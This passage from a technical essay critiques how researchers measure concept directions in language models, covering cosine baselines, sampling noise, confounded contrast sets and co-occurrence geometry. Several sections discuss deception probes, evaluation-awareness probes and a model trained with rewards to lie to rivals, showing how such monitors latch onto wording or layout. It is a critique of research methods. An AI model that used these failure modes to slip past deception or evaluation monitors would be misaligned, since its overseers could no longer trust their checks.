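The correlation between the two projections is 0.9, but the cosine between the two directions is 0. Each direction is 84 degrees away from m, but hidden states vary so much along m that m still accounts for most of the variation in both projections. A researcher who plotted one projection against the other would see points close to a diagonal line and might conclude that the model had one representation for both concepts.

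Two directions can also have a cosine similarity of 0.9 even though the projections of hidden states onto them are almost uncorrelated. This can happen if the directions mainly share a component along which hidden states hardly vary.

The correlation depends on the texts used to measure it. If m were the difference between formal and casual writing, texts that were all equally formal would not vary along m. Σ would then be I, and the correlation would drop from 0.9 to 0, even though the model and both directions were unchanged. The size of correlations that arise by chance also depends on the texts. With 5,120 dimensions and the Σ of the example, the correlation between projections onto two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.12, roughly nine times that of the cosine.

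Correlation is better than ordinary cosine similarity at predicting whether a probe will work on new data. Ying and colleagues trained probes to separate true from false statements in several domains, such as logic, fiction and ethics, and tested each probe on the other domains. They call the formula above the Mahalanobis cosine similarity and compute it with the covariance of the test data. This measure accounted for 98% of the variance in how well the probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This is largely expected, since two probes whose scores rise and fall together on a dataset will sort its examples in much the same way. The result doesn't show that the model uses one representation in both domains.

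This distinction matters when a paper claims near-perfect alignment. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu, Song and Wang, 2025) reports values of 0.964 and 0.995 for its "valence-assent axis". These are correlations of projections, so the cosines could be much lower.

Metzgar's comparison mixes two kinds of direction, the partner probe's weights w and a difference in means v. Their inner product w · v is the probe's average score on the human prompts minus its average score on the AI prompts. Unlike the cosine, it does not depend on the units of the hidden states.

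### Noise and split-half reliability

A difference in means from a limited number of texts is the true difference plus noise. To measure the noise, a researcher splits the texts into two halves, computes a direction from each, and takes the cosine between the two results. This is the direction's split-half reliability. If the noise is independent, the cosine to expect between measured directions for two concepts is about

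measured cosine ≈ true cosine × √(r_u · r_v)

where r_u and r_v are the cosines between two independent measurements of each direction, made with the same number of texts. If both are 0.45, even two identical concepts would have a measured cosine of only 0.45.

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, measured this on an unusually large scale. They chose 1,036 pairs of opposites relevant to AI safety, such as honesty and deception, and wrote a description of one or two sentences for each. Two language models then generated 1,000 stories for each side of each pair, about two million in total, in five languages and ten genres. Each story expressing a concept was matched with one that had the same setup but expressed the opposite. Scherbakov and colleagues ran the stories through six models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, averaged each story's hidden states,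 excluding the first 50 tokens, and took the difference in means between the two sides of each pair.

A probe can classify accurately even when its direction is too imprecise to compare with others. When two vectors for the same concept were computed independently from only 8 stories per side, their cosine was 0.39–0.47, yet they ranked a new story with the concept above one with its opposite 81–93% of the time. The cosine rose to 0.91–0.93 with 128 stories per side and to 0.994–0.995 with 500 matched pairs.

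Metzgar used 40 prompts per side. If her prompts were as noisy as these stories, two independent estimates of the same vector would have a cosine of about 0.8. The noise may also differ between her dimensions. Scherbakov and colleagues found that vectors needed more stories when the two sides of a pair used similar vocabulary, as with truthfulness and lying. If the biological control in Metzgar's study is noisier than the mental dimensions, the extra noise alone would lower its cosine with the partner direction. Resampling the prompts shows how much a cosine varies but doesn't correct this bias.

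The study also gives a baseline from real concepts. In Qwen3-8B, the vector for warmth versus coldness had a median cosine of 0.163 with the other 1,035 vectors, which would be ten standard deviations from zero for random directions in the model's 4,096 dimensions. Its closest neighbors had much higher cosines, with 0.943 for empathy versus indifference and 0.850 for care versus harm. A few dominant coordinates are unlikely to explain these high cosines, since a typical vector in the middle layers has substantial entries in hundreds of coordinates.

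Two vectors with a cosine as high as 0.943 are still 19 degrees apart. Two vectors for the same concept, each computed from a different half of the stories, are only about 6 degrees apart. Scherbakov and colleagues checked three models and found that every concept's distance to its nearest neighbor was more than 2.4 times the noise. They conclude that even close neighbors are distinguishable, rather than repeated measurements of one direction.

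This conclusion holds for random halves of the same collection of stories. Between vectors for the same concept taken from the two generator models' stories, the median cosine was about 0.87, an angle of roughly 30 degrees. For a typical concept, changing the generator model therefore rotates the direction by more than the angle between warmth and empathy. The warmth and empathy vectors could shift together and stay distinct, but the noise between random halves clearly understates how much a direction depends on its examples.

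For this reason, the two halves should come from different sources. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) does this for emotions in a speech model by splitting ten speakers into two halves. The direction for "angry" from one half had a cosine of 0.65 with "angry" from the other half, and nearly as high a cosine, 0.60, with "surprise". "Sad" was clearly distinct, since its cosine with itself across halves was 0.58 higher than its cosine with the closest other emotion. When the same speakers were used for both emotions, about a third of the apparent similarity came from that overlap.

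A low cosine between two concepts' directions doesn't show that the model keeps the concepts separate. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports split-half cosines of at least 0.91 for most of its vectors, but only 0.45 to 0.84 for the emotion and spatial image vectors of two models, so a weak match involving those vectors may be noise. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) found low cosines even between steering vectors trained for the same task with only the random seed changed. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) reports an average absolute cosine of 0.038 between directions that two different methods produced from the same concepts.

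### Word frequency and arbitrary scales

Cosines also depend on how common a word is. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) studied this in BERT, an early language model, in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*. They used pairs of sentences that shared a word, and experts had judged whether the word meant the same thing in both. Among the most frequent words, the experts judged the meaning to be the same in 54% of pairs, but only 25% of pairs reached the cosine threshold that best matched human judgments overall. Frequent words had lower cosines even after the researchers accounted for how many senses each word has. A likely reason is that BERT's representations of a frequent word spread over a larger region, so two uses of it tend to be further apart.

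The finding is about single words in an old model. A difference in means averages over many contexts, which should reduce the effect, but the effect could still matter if a contrast set compares common words such as "friend" with rare ones such as "subroutine".

A more radical objection is that cosines can be arbitrary. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck and colleagues (2024) examined linear models used to recommend products. Such a model gives every user and every item a vector and predicts a rating from their inner product. Suppose two items have vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their cosine is 0. If we triple the first coordinate of every item and divide the first coordinate of every user by three, the cosine becomes 0.8. If we do this to the second coordinate instead, it becomes −0.8. All three versions make the same predictions, so the cosine depends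 on incidental details of training. Steck and colleagues expected similar or worse problems in deep networks but did not test any.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the problem comes from the training, since the ambiguity disappears if every vector must have length 1. Language models don't meet that condition exactly, but many rescale each hidden state to a standard size before every block. Tripling one coordinate would therefore change the others and usually the output, so the simple trick used on the recommendation model doesn't work here. But rescaling doesn't make distances along different coordinates comparable in meaning, and an ordinary cosine treats them as if they were.

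### Baselines for a claim of alignment

A report that two directions are aligned should give more than a cosine and a p-value. The following would let a reader judge the size of the result:

- The signed cosine, the number of dimensions, the layer, and the tokens used, including whether an average contains the first token.
- The cosines with directions for many unrelated concepts, built by the same method. Metzgar's shapes control is one example, but several dozen would show how unusual the mental dimensions are.
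- The cosine after randomly reassigning the texts of a contrast set to its two sides, many times over. This removes the concept and keeps the uneven spread of the hidden states.
- The cosine of each direction with a second version of itself, from texts by a different writer or with a different template.
- The correlation of the projections on a named set of texts, next to the correlations that random directions give on the same texts.
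- The result after standardizing the coordinates, to show whether it depends on a few large ones.
- For a probe and a difference in means, the average change in the probe's score between the two sides of the contrast set, in standard deviations of the score.

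## Alignment caused by the example sentences

The example sentences can give two directions a high cosine that chance and noise cannot explain. The two groups in a contrast set are meant to differ only in one concept, but they nearly always differ in other ways. If the contrast sets for two concepts share an extra difference, the concepts' directions will be aligned even if the model represents the concepts independently.

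### What a difference in means contains

Under the linear representation hypothesis, a hidden state is a sum of vectors, one for each property of the text. The difference in means is then also a sum of those vectors, and the weight of each depends on how much more common the property is in one group than in the other:

v = (p₁ − q₁) c₁ + (p₂ − q₂) c₂ + …

Here p₁ is the share of texts in the first group that have property 1, and q₁ is the share in the second. The concept itself has a weight of 1 if every text in the first group has it and none in the second does. If 60% of the first group are questions and 20% of the second are, the vector for being a question gets a weight of 0.4. Adding more texts in the same proportions would not change this weight.

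In practice, the two groups often differ in length, syntax, word overlap, answer format and the framing of the task, as Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLexSteer*, point out. A simple calculation shows how much alignment one such nuisance can cause. Let a and b be perpendicular directions of length 1 for two concepts, and let n be a direction of length 1 for the nuisance, perpendicular to both. If each contrast set picks up an amount k of the nuisance, the measured directions are

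u = a + k n

v = b + k n

Their inner product is k², since all the other terms are zero, and each has a squared length of 1 + k². The cosine is therefore

cos(u, v) = k² / (1 + k²)

Two unrelated concepts have a cosine of 0.5 when the nuisance is as large as the concept (k = 1), and 0.8 when the nuisance is twice as large. If the nuisance appears with the presence of one concept and the absence of the other, the cosine is negative, and can be strongly so.

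All of Metzgar's mental prompts name a human or an AI, and this shared wording can itself align the dimensions. Let n be the difference that the naming makes, and let k be the size of n relative to the difference that the mental content makes. If k = 1, any two of the ten dimensions have a cosine of 0.5, even if emotions and attention are unrelated in the model. If the partner direction is n itself, its cosine with each dimension is k/√(1 + k²), which is 0.71 for k = 1, or 0.5 when squared. Metzgar's code-word control does not address this, because it tests only the partner probe.

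The value of k in her model is unknown, but a researcher could easily estimate it by computing a direction from prompts that mention a human or an AI and little else, then projecting each mental vector onto that direction.

### Properties that occur together

Even well-worded example sentences can cause alignment if the concepts tend to occur together in them. Suppose a researcher labels each of 100 nouns as animate or inanimate, and also as a human or an artifact (a man-made object).

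| | Human | Artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Animate | 45 words, such as "nurse" | 5 words, such as "android" |
| Inanimate | 5 words, such as "corpse" | 45 words, such as "hammer" |

Each word has a score x, which is 1 for animate and −1 for inanimate, and a score y, which is 1 for human and −1 for artifact. The scores agree for 90 words and disagree for 10, so their correlation is ρ = 0.8. Suppose the model encodes the two properties along perpendicular unit vectors a and b, so that each word's hidden state is x a + y b.

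All 50 animate words have x = 1. Of these, 45 have y = 1 and 5 have y = −1, so their average y is 0.8. The mean of the animate words is a + 0.8b, and the mean of the inanimate words is −a − 0.8b. Subtracting gives the measured animacy direction, and the same steps give the human-versus-artifact direction:

u = 2(a + ρb)

v = 2(ρa + b)

Their inner product is 8ρ and each has a squared length of 4(1 + ρ²), so

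cos(u, v) = 2ρ / (1 + ρ²)

For ρ = 0.8, the cosine is 1.6/1.64, or 0.976. The measured directions are only 13 degrees apart, although the model's own directions for the two properties are 90 degrees apart. Weaker correlations still have a large effect, giving a cosine of 0.8 for ρ = 0.5 and 0.38 for ρ = 0.2.

A crossed design removes this problem. With 25 words in each of the four cells, ρ is 0, the measured directions are 2a and 2b, and their cosine is 0. If the researcher can find only five animate artifacts, averaging the hidden states within each cell and weighting the four averages equally also works, but the result is noisier because two of the averages come from only five words each. For Metzgar's emotions dimension, the four cells would be a human with an emotion, a human without one, an AI with an emotion and an AI without one.

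A probe can do better than a difference in means on the original 100 words. The widest-margin classifier for animate and inanimate words has weights only along a, because only x sorts the ten exceptions correctly. Without those exceptions, ρ would be 1 and no method could separate the two properties.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing and demonstrates it with a game. The model's instructions contain a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. When it talks to an ally, the true bit and the answer it should give are always the same, so a probe trained only on ally examples can't distinguish the two.

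Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Google's Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained on conversations with allies should score a rival conversation higher if its bit is 1 than if it is 0, but it did so in only 0.6% of pairs. A probe trained on both allies and rivals ranked every pair correctly, which suggests that the model still represented the truth. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, but a lack of data would push the first probe toward 50%, not toward 0%. In four of the models trained with rewards, the two kinds of probe had final-layer cosines of 0.53–0.59, far above chance, even though only the second kind had training data that could separate the truth from the expected answer.

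### Directions that contain the answer

Matching the questions on both sides of a contrast set is not enough if the model's answers differ. Yuan and Vlachos (2026) show this in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* with a test of logical inference. The model reads two sentences and labels the second an "entailment" if it follows from the first or a "contradiction" if it conflicts with it. For example, "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails "Bob is a friend of Alice", while "Alice is married to Bob" contradicts "Alice is married to Alice". Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered "entailment" almost every time, so it was right on 99.7% of the entailments and none of the 4,957 contradictions.

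To correct this, Yuan and Vlachos computed a steering vector from contradictions alone. They took 100 that the model correctly labeled "contradiction" when the prompt included solved examples and 100 that it wrongly labeled "entailment" without them, then subtracted the mean of the second group from that of the first. The logical task was the same in both groups, but the groups differed in the model's answer and in whether the prompt included solved examples.

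Adding the vector at layer 13 of 16 raised accuracy on contradictions to 100%. But when Yuan and Vlachos added it on 500 entailments, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now labeled 298 of them contradictions. A vector that improved the model's logic should not have harmed entailments. Adding the vector only at the token where the model writes its label produced the full gain on contradictions, while adding it only as the model wrote out its reasoning had no effect.

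Yuan and Vlachos also tried raising the score of the word "contradiction" by a constant, which gave the same accuracy as the vector on three other reasoning tests. This comparison is weaker than it looks because both methods made the Llama model answer "contradiction" to every question in those tests, so their accuracy had to be the same.

The main result comes from one small model, and Yuan and Vlachos leave measuring the cosine between the vector and the direction for the label to future work. They also write that no steering strength fixes contradictions without damaging entailments, but a table in the paper lists perfect accuracy at several lower strengths. Still, the drop to 40.4% is hard to explain if the vector mainly improves reasoning.

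Example sentences can align the directions for two unrelated concepts. Suppose a researcher finds one direction by asking the model whether a character is human and another by asking whether a character is sad, and reads both from the token just before the model answers. If the answer is "yes" when the concept is present and "no" when it is absent, both directions contain the difference between "yes" and "no". In late layers, where the model is about to produce its answer, this difference may be large compared with the concepts themselves.

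### Trigger words and prompt formats

Much of the direction a probe learns for harmful requests can come from the wording of the examples. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven models to distinguish harmful requests from ordinary instructions or questions. The probes were right at least 98% of the time on new prompts from the same collections. But a classifier that only counted words and short phrases was right 84–100% of the time, so the probes could have reached their scores without any information about harm.

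Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request while keeping its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probe for Gemma-3-4b had correctly classified 99.0% of the original requests from one collection, but it correctly classified only 24.4% of the harmless versions and labeled the rest harmful. When GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless versions, accuracy rose to 82.7%, and for two larger models it rose to at least 96%. The probes had therefore learned the typical phrasing of harmful requests. However, word-for-word replacement can produce odd sentences, so accuracy may have risen partly because rephrasing made them normal again.

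The probes also responded to individual words. They wrongly flagged as harmful 40–80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. The models classified 96.5–100% of prompts correctly when asked directly whether they were harmful, so they had information about harmfulness that the probes' directions did not isolate.

Layout can have an even stronger effect than wording. Researchers have trained probes to tell whether a model is being evaluated or is in ordinary use (deployment). Evaluation prompts are usually benchmark questions with a fixed layout, such as multiple choice, while deployment prompts are casual messages. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separates layout from context by using evaluation and deployment prompts in both benchmark and casual layouts. It compares two kinds of probe trained on Llama-3.1-8B.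 The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and casual user messages, while the crossed probe was trained on all four kinds of prompt. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation.

| Prompts | Standard probe | Crossed probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual prompts from an evaluation dataset | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Casual user messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
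| User messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had learned the layout of the prompts, not their length or formality. Devbunova had matched the lengths of the prompts in the probe's training data, and rewriting user messages in an academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect.

The crossed probe's success is harder to interpret. Devbunova varied the prompts' layout independently of their purpose, but didn't do the same for their source. All the evaluation prompts came from benchmark datasets, and all the deployment prompts came from one collection of user conversations. The casual evaluation prompts were the opening lines of dialogues, which may not look like a test, so the probe could have succeeded by recognizing where the prompts came from.

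Even for a single concept, the direction depends heavily on the wording of the prompts. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six ways to announce an evaluation and six ways to describe ordinary use, then used all 36 pairings around identical task texts. Across ten models, directions with the same wording but different tasks had an average cosine of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions with different wordings.

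The second average includes pairs of directions that have the same wording for either the evaluation prompt or the deployment prompt. Noël attributes 27.3% of the variance in the directions to a component common to all wordings, 39.9% to the wording of the evaluation prompt and 31.5% to the wording of the deployment prompt. These percentages imply that two directions with neither wording in common have a cosine of only about 0.27. As with the stories of Scherbakov and colleagues, comparing random halves would not reveal this dependence on wording.

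It is similarly unclear what deception probes measure. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that the choice of system prompt explains 70.6% of the variance in their performance and the training data only 2.5%, which it says suggests that the probes detect an intention to deceive. The result would be the same if the directions mostly reflected the wording of the instructions, as Noël found for evaluation. Detecting intention also doesn't easily explain why, in tests described in *Position* (2026), existing deception probes often raised false alarms on sarcasm and recited text, which sound deceptive but are honest.

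von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested whether probes for truth and deception respond to obedience instead. Developers train models to be honest, so a false statement usually breaks a rule as well. In the test, telling the truth breaks the rule. The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe compares the correct answer in round brackets, "(13)", with a wrong answer in the required format, "[11]". On Llama 3.3 70B, every earlier probe except one ranked most of the obedient false answers as more truthful. The exception had scored far below chance on other tests.

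Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe with added examples in which following the instructions means giving the wrong answer. It correctly ranked every pair in the obedience test. It also correctly ranked 97.6% of pairs in a test where both the true and the false answer followed instructions to play a character, such as a flat-earther. But passing a test for known confounds doesn't rule out others. On Gemma 4, one earlier probe did almost perfectly on the obedience test and on two tests for other confounds, but correctly ranked only 17% of pairs in the test with characters. That low score must be due to some difference that von Klinski and colleagues have not identified.

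### Remedies and their limits

Word-disjoint contrast sets, in which no informative word appears in the examples for both concepts, can reduce lexical confounds. The pronouns "she" and "he" then can't align the directions for animacy and human partners by appearing in both sets. But if one set uses "human" and the other uses "person", the hidden states for those words will still be similar. *AutoLexSteer* keeps the target word out of the examples. To find a direction from "treasury" to "bank", it prompts the model to guess each word from a list of clues. Both lists might contain "money" and "finance", but only the "bank" list would have "teller" and "account", and only the "treasury" list would have "bonds" and "reserve". A program discards pairs that give away the answer or differ much in length. The resulting vectors shifted sentences toward the target word with little effect on unrelated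 sentences, but they still include differences between clue words, such as "teller" and "bonds".

Paraphrasing varies the wording without changing the concept. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that training deception probes on four writing styles was enough for them to work on styles absent from their training data. Based on the variance shares for Noël's prompts, averaging over six wordings on each side would raise the expected cosine between two independently built directions from about 0.27 to 0.70. Paraphrasing helps only if both sides of the contrast set are paraphrased in the same styles. It also doesn't remove patterns in the content, such as every emotional character being human.

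Scherbakov and colleagues generated their stories in five languages, which is a stronger version of the same remedy. A direction that is the same in English and Japanese can't depend on the spelling of English words. But translations preserve topic, layout and relative length, and names like "ChatGPT" are often the same in every language.

Researchers can remove a confound with the answer by balancing the labels, so that "yes" and "no" are equally common on both sides of the comparison. Jayabahu assigned new letters to 0 and 1 in every conversation, so the bit could not be inferred from the letter the model was about to write. Balancing is difficult when researchers compare right with wrong answers. Yuan and Vlachos would have needed entailments that the model got wrong to balance their groups, but it got only about 30 out of 11,427 wrong.

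Matched pairs keep as much as possible constant. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts with the same task, style, length and topic, and changes only the wording that indicates an evaluation or ordinary use. This removes accidental differences, but the direction may still represent that wording rather than the idea of being evaluated. For mental concepts, researchers can describe the same person with and without a mental state, which also serves as a control in studies of how models attribute minds.

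If the nuisance is still in the vector, a researcher can try to project it out by subtracting the component along n. In the first calculation above, this turns a + k n into a and brings the cosine down to 0. It requires a good estimate of n, however. If the estimate is wrong by an angle θ, a common remainder of length k sin θ stays in both vectors, and the cosine is

k² sin²θ / (1 + k² sin²θ)

Scherbakov and colleagues found that vectors for the same concept were typically about 30 degrees apart when different models wrote the stories. With an error of that size and k = 2, projection lowers the cosine only from 0.8 to 0.5.

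Projection also requires the researcher to know what the nuisance is. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) searched for it with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each vector from a small number of components. They trained it on differences between individual hidden states, then steered with each component and asked another language model to describe the effect. In a vector for unsafe responses, they found components related to refusing requests, and removing these changed the model's behavior in targeted ways. A researcher still has to decide which components belong to the concept.

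That decision matters most when the suspected nuisance is also the direction under study. Suppose a researcher projects the human-versus-AI difference out of the emotions vector and then compares the result with the partner direction. If that difference is similar to the partner direction, the cosine will be close to zero whether or not the model connects emotions with human partners, because projection also removes any genuine overlap. A crossed design, with emotions equally common in the human and AI examples, avoids this problem, and any remaining alignment with the partner direction cannot come from naming humans more often on one side.

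## Alignment learned from co-occurrence in training data

A crossed design removes the alignment that comes from the example sentences, but two directions can stay aligned because the model learned them that way. In the example of the 100 nouns, balancing the words brought the cosine down to 0 only because the model's vectors for the two properties were perpendicular by assumption. If their cosine had been 0.6, a perfectly balanced set of examples would also have given 0.6.

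The text a model was trained on is a likely source of such alignment. A model trained to predict words learns which words occur near each other, and those patterns affect the angles between its vectors.

### Words that appear together and words in similar contexts

Two words can get similar vectors because they appear in similar contexts, even if they never appear together. "Nurse" often appears in the same sentence as "hospital" and less often with "teacher", but "nurse" and "teacher" share many neighboring words, such as "salary" and "said". "Robot" and "thermostat" rarely appear together, but both appear near "install" and "battery".

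Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two words appear near each other than they would by chance:

PMI(i, j) = log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ]

P(i, j) is the probability that a random pair of nearby words consists of i and j, and P(i) is the share of all words that are i. Dividing by P(i) P(j) corrects for frequency, since a common word like "the" appears near most other words. With base-2 logarithms, a PMI of 1 means that i and j appear near each other twice as often as expected by chance, and −1 means half as often. The values below are invented.

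| | said | salary | install | battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 2 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| teacher | 1 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| robot | 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| thermostat | −1 | −2 | 2 | 1 |

If we treat the table's rows as vectors, the cosine is 0.8 between "nurse" and "teacher" and 0.7 between "robot" and "thermostat", even though the table doesn't record how often the words in either pair appear together. "Robot" has a less negative cosine with "nurse" (−0.5) than "thermostat" does (−0.9), partly because robots in stories talk.

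Differences between words align as well. "Nurse" minus "thermostat" is (3, 3, −4, −2) and "teacher" minus "robot" is (0, 3, −3, −4), which gives a cosine of 0.81. These two contrasts align without sharing a word, so using different words in each contrast set would not prevent the alignment.

### How prediction turns counts into geometry

Word2vec, the method behind the "king" and "queen" example from 2013, gives each word a vector and adjusts the vectors until they predict which words appear near each other. In 2014 Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed that one version of it implicitly factorises the table of PMI values, shifted by a constant. Factorising means finding a short vector w for each word such that

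w_i · w_j ≈ PMI(i, j)

The method scores a pair of words by an inner product, and the score that predicts best is the logarithm of how far the pair exceeds chance. (Word2vec actually keeps two vectors per word, one for the word itself and one for its role as a neighbor, but the simpler formula captures the idea.)

A vocabulary of 25,000 words has 625 million PMI values, and vectors with a few hundred entries cannot reproduce them all. The vectors keep the strongest patterns, which are the leading eigenvectors of the PMI table. Patterns that affect thousands of words survive, while peculiarities of a single pair are mostly lost.

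### Words as lists of attributes

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, explain why such vectors contain concept directions. In their model, a word is a list of d attributes, each with the value +1 or −1, such as royal or not royal, and feminine or masculine. Each attribute affects a word's neighbors independently of the others, so

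P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) F₁(i, j) F₂(i, j) … F_d(i, j)

The factor F₁ depends only on the first attribute of the two words. In the simplest version, it is 1 + s if the words have the same value for that attribute and 1 − s if they don't. If the attribute is gender and s is 0.5, words of the same gender appear together 1.5 times as often as they would without this factor, and words of opposite gender half as often.

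Let P(a|i) be the probability of finding the word a near the word i. It equals P(a, i) / P(i), which is P(a) F₁(a, i) … F_d(a, i). "Queen" and "king" differ only in gender, so when we divide P(a|queen) by P(a|king), P(a) and all the factors for other attributes cancel:

P(a|queen) / P(a|king) = F₁(a, queen) / F₁(a, king)

The right side depends only on the gender of a. For a feminine word such as "dress", it is 1.5/0.5 = 3, so "dress" is three times as likely to appear near "queen" as near "king". The ratio is the same for "woman" and "man", and for every other pair that differs only in gender.

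Taking logarithms turns the ratios into differences of PMI, and PMI is an inner product of word vectors. For every word a,

w_a · (w_queen − w_king) = w_a · (w_woman − w_man)

If the word vectors span the space, two vectors that have the same inner product with all of them are identical. The difference between "queen" and "king" is therefore the same vector as the difference between "woman" and "man", so gender has a single direction.

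In the simplest version of the model, independent attributes have orthogonal directions. Korchinski and colleagues give an example with two attributes, royalty with strength s₁ and gender with strength s₂. Their vector for "man" is 2(1, −√s₁, −√s₂). Changing the sign of the second entry gives "king", and changing the sign of the third gives "woman". "King" minus "man" is then (0, 4√s₁, 0) and "woman" minus "man" is (0, 0, 4√s₂), so the cosine between the two differences is 0.

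The gender direction is determined mainly by how masculine and feminine words co-occur with everything else, and does not depend on "king" and "queen" appearing together. Korchinski and colleagues computed vectors from Wikipedia and tested them on analogies from a standard set of 19,544. Accuracy barely fell when they deleted the co-occurrences between the paired words in an analogy. Such pairs account for few of the co-occurrence statistics. A model with eight attributes has 256 words and 65,536 PMI values, and only 256 of those values belong to pairs that differ in gender alone.

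### When attributes are correlated

Real attributes are rarely independent. Let the first attribute be whether a word concerns people and the second whether it concerns feelings, and suppose that words about people tend to appear near words about feelings. Apart from a constant, the PMI then has an extra term of strength c that links the two attributes:

PMI(i, j) = γ [x_i x_j + y_i y_j] + c [x_i y_j + y_i x_j]

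Here x and y are the values of the two attributes, and γ is the strength of each one alone. If we write each word's vector as x a + y b, the inner product of two word vectors contains the same four products of attributes. Matching them gives a · a = b · b = γ and a · b = c, and therefore

cos(a, b) = c / γ

Each attribute still has a single direction, but the two directions are no longer perpendicular. With γ = 1 and c = 0.6, their cosine is 0.6, and rearranging the example words does not change it.

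Compression can also align two attributes if they tend to occur in the same words. Suppose the animate and human attributes have a correlation of ρ = 0.8 across a vocabulary. If both are equally strong, the strongest pattern in the PMI table is their sum, with a weight proportional to 1 + ρ = 1.8, while their difference has a weight proportional to 1 − ρ = 0.2. If the vectors have room for only one dimension, they keep only the sum, and the two attributes have a cosine of 1. If they also keep the difference, but at half its proper length, the cosine is (1 − 0.25) / (1 + 0.25) = 0.6. A crossed set of words would measure this alignment correctly, because the correlation that caused it is in the vocabulary the vectors were learned from.

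### Months, years and maps

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, extend this approach to attributes with a continuous range, such as the time of year. In Wikipedia, how often two months appear together depends almost entirely on the number of months between them. From this symmetry, Karkada and colleagues derive the vector for a month at position x in the year, where x runs from −1 to 1:

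w(x) ∝ (A₁ cos πx, A₁ sin πx, A₂ cos 2πx, A₂ sin 2πx, …)

The amplitudes A₁, A₂ and so on decrease, so the first two coordinates dominate and the months form a circle. Measured from its center, January and February are 30 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.87, and January and July are 180 degrees apart, with a cosine of −1. A similar derivation predicts that historical years lie on an open curve and that places form something like a map.

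Karkada and colleagues found these shapes in word vectors computed from Wikipedia and in the hidden states of Google's Gemma 2 2B. They also checked US states in EmbeddingGemma, a model that turns whole texts into vectors. The shapes matched the theory well, though it usually did not predict the absolute size of the components. Some of the departures are easy to explain, such as the kinks in the curve for years at the two world wars, which many Wikipedia articles discuss. In Gemma, the largest component for US states reflected how many tokens a name has, separating "New York" from states with one-token names. Karkada and colleagues therefore left that component out of the comparison.

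They then edited the co-occurrence table to remove the months' tendency to appear together. Word vectors with 1,000 entries still placed the months in a circle, in the right order. The table still contained the months' co-occurrences with many seasonal words, such as "ski" and "beach". The 12 months and ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the circle, while the months and the number words "one" to "seventeen" were not.

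This is good evidence that the circle in word vectors comes from the corpus as a whole and not from the months alone. The evidence for Gemma is weaker because Karkada and colleagues did not retrain the model on altered text. They found only that the predicted and observed shapes match closely.

### Branches of a hierarchy

In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) apply the theory to categories. They use WordNet, a database that links each word to its more general category, such as "bird" to "animal" and "animal" to "organism". The average strength of co-occurrence between two words falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between them. They show that the principal components of the word vectors should then follow the hierarchy from the top down. For organisms, one component separates plants from animals, and later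 ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.

In the fitted curve, each step multiplies the strength by about 0.29. If word vectors reproduced the curve exactly, "bird" would have a cosine of 0.29 with "animal", 0.08 with "fish" and less than 0.01 with "flower". The contrast "bird" minus "flower" would have a cosine of 0.08 with "fish" minus "tree", because both run from plants to animals. This alignment is small, but contrasts between averages over many animals and many plants would align more strongly, because averaging reduces the detail about individual words.

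For each starting word, Nava and Wyart sampled up to 5,000 groups of 15 words that form complete branching trees, and compared the main components of the words' vectors with the predicted ones. Word vectors from co-occurrence matched the prediction much better than the same vectors with shuffled labels. So did Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors, which the model uses to score possible next tokens. This test is fairly easy for Gemma to pass, because any model that represents the categories for any reason would probably pass it.

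Park, Choe, Jiang and Veitch argued that the difference between "bird" and "animal" should be perpendicular to "animal", because switching a text from birds to fish should not affect whether it is about an animal. Nava and Wyart got nearly the same right angles from vectors built only from their fitted co-occurrence curve, so the right angles alone are not evidence that the model has a special mechanism for categories.

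### More features than dimensions

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that Llama 3 8B has hidden states of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of over 128,000 tokens. At most 4,096 directions can be mutually perpendicular, so if the model gives every token and concept its own direction, many pairs of directions must have nonzero cosines. Storing more features than dimensions in this way is called superposition, where a feature is anything the model represents with a direction.

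The cost is interference. If a hidden state is a sum of features with strengths a₁, a₂ and so on, along directions v₁, v₂ and so on of length 1, then projecting it onto the direction of feature 1 gives

v₁ · h = a₁ + a₂ (v₁ · v₂) + a₃ (v₁ · v₃) + …

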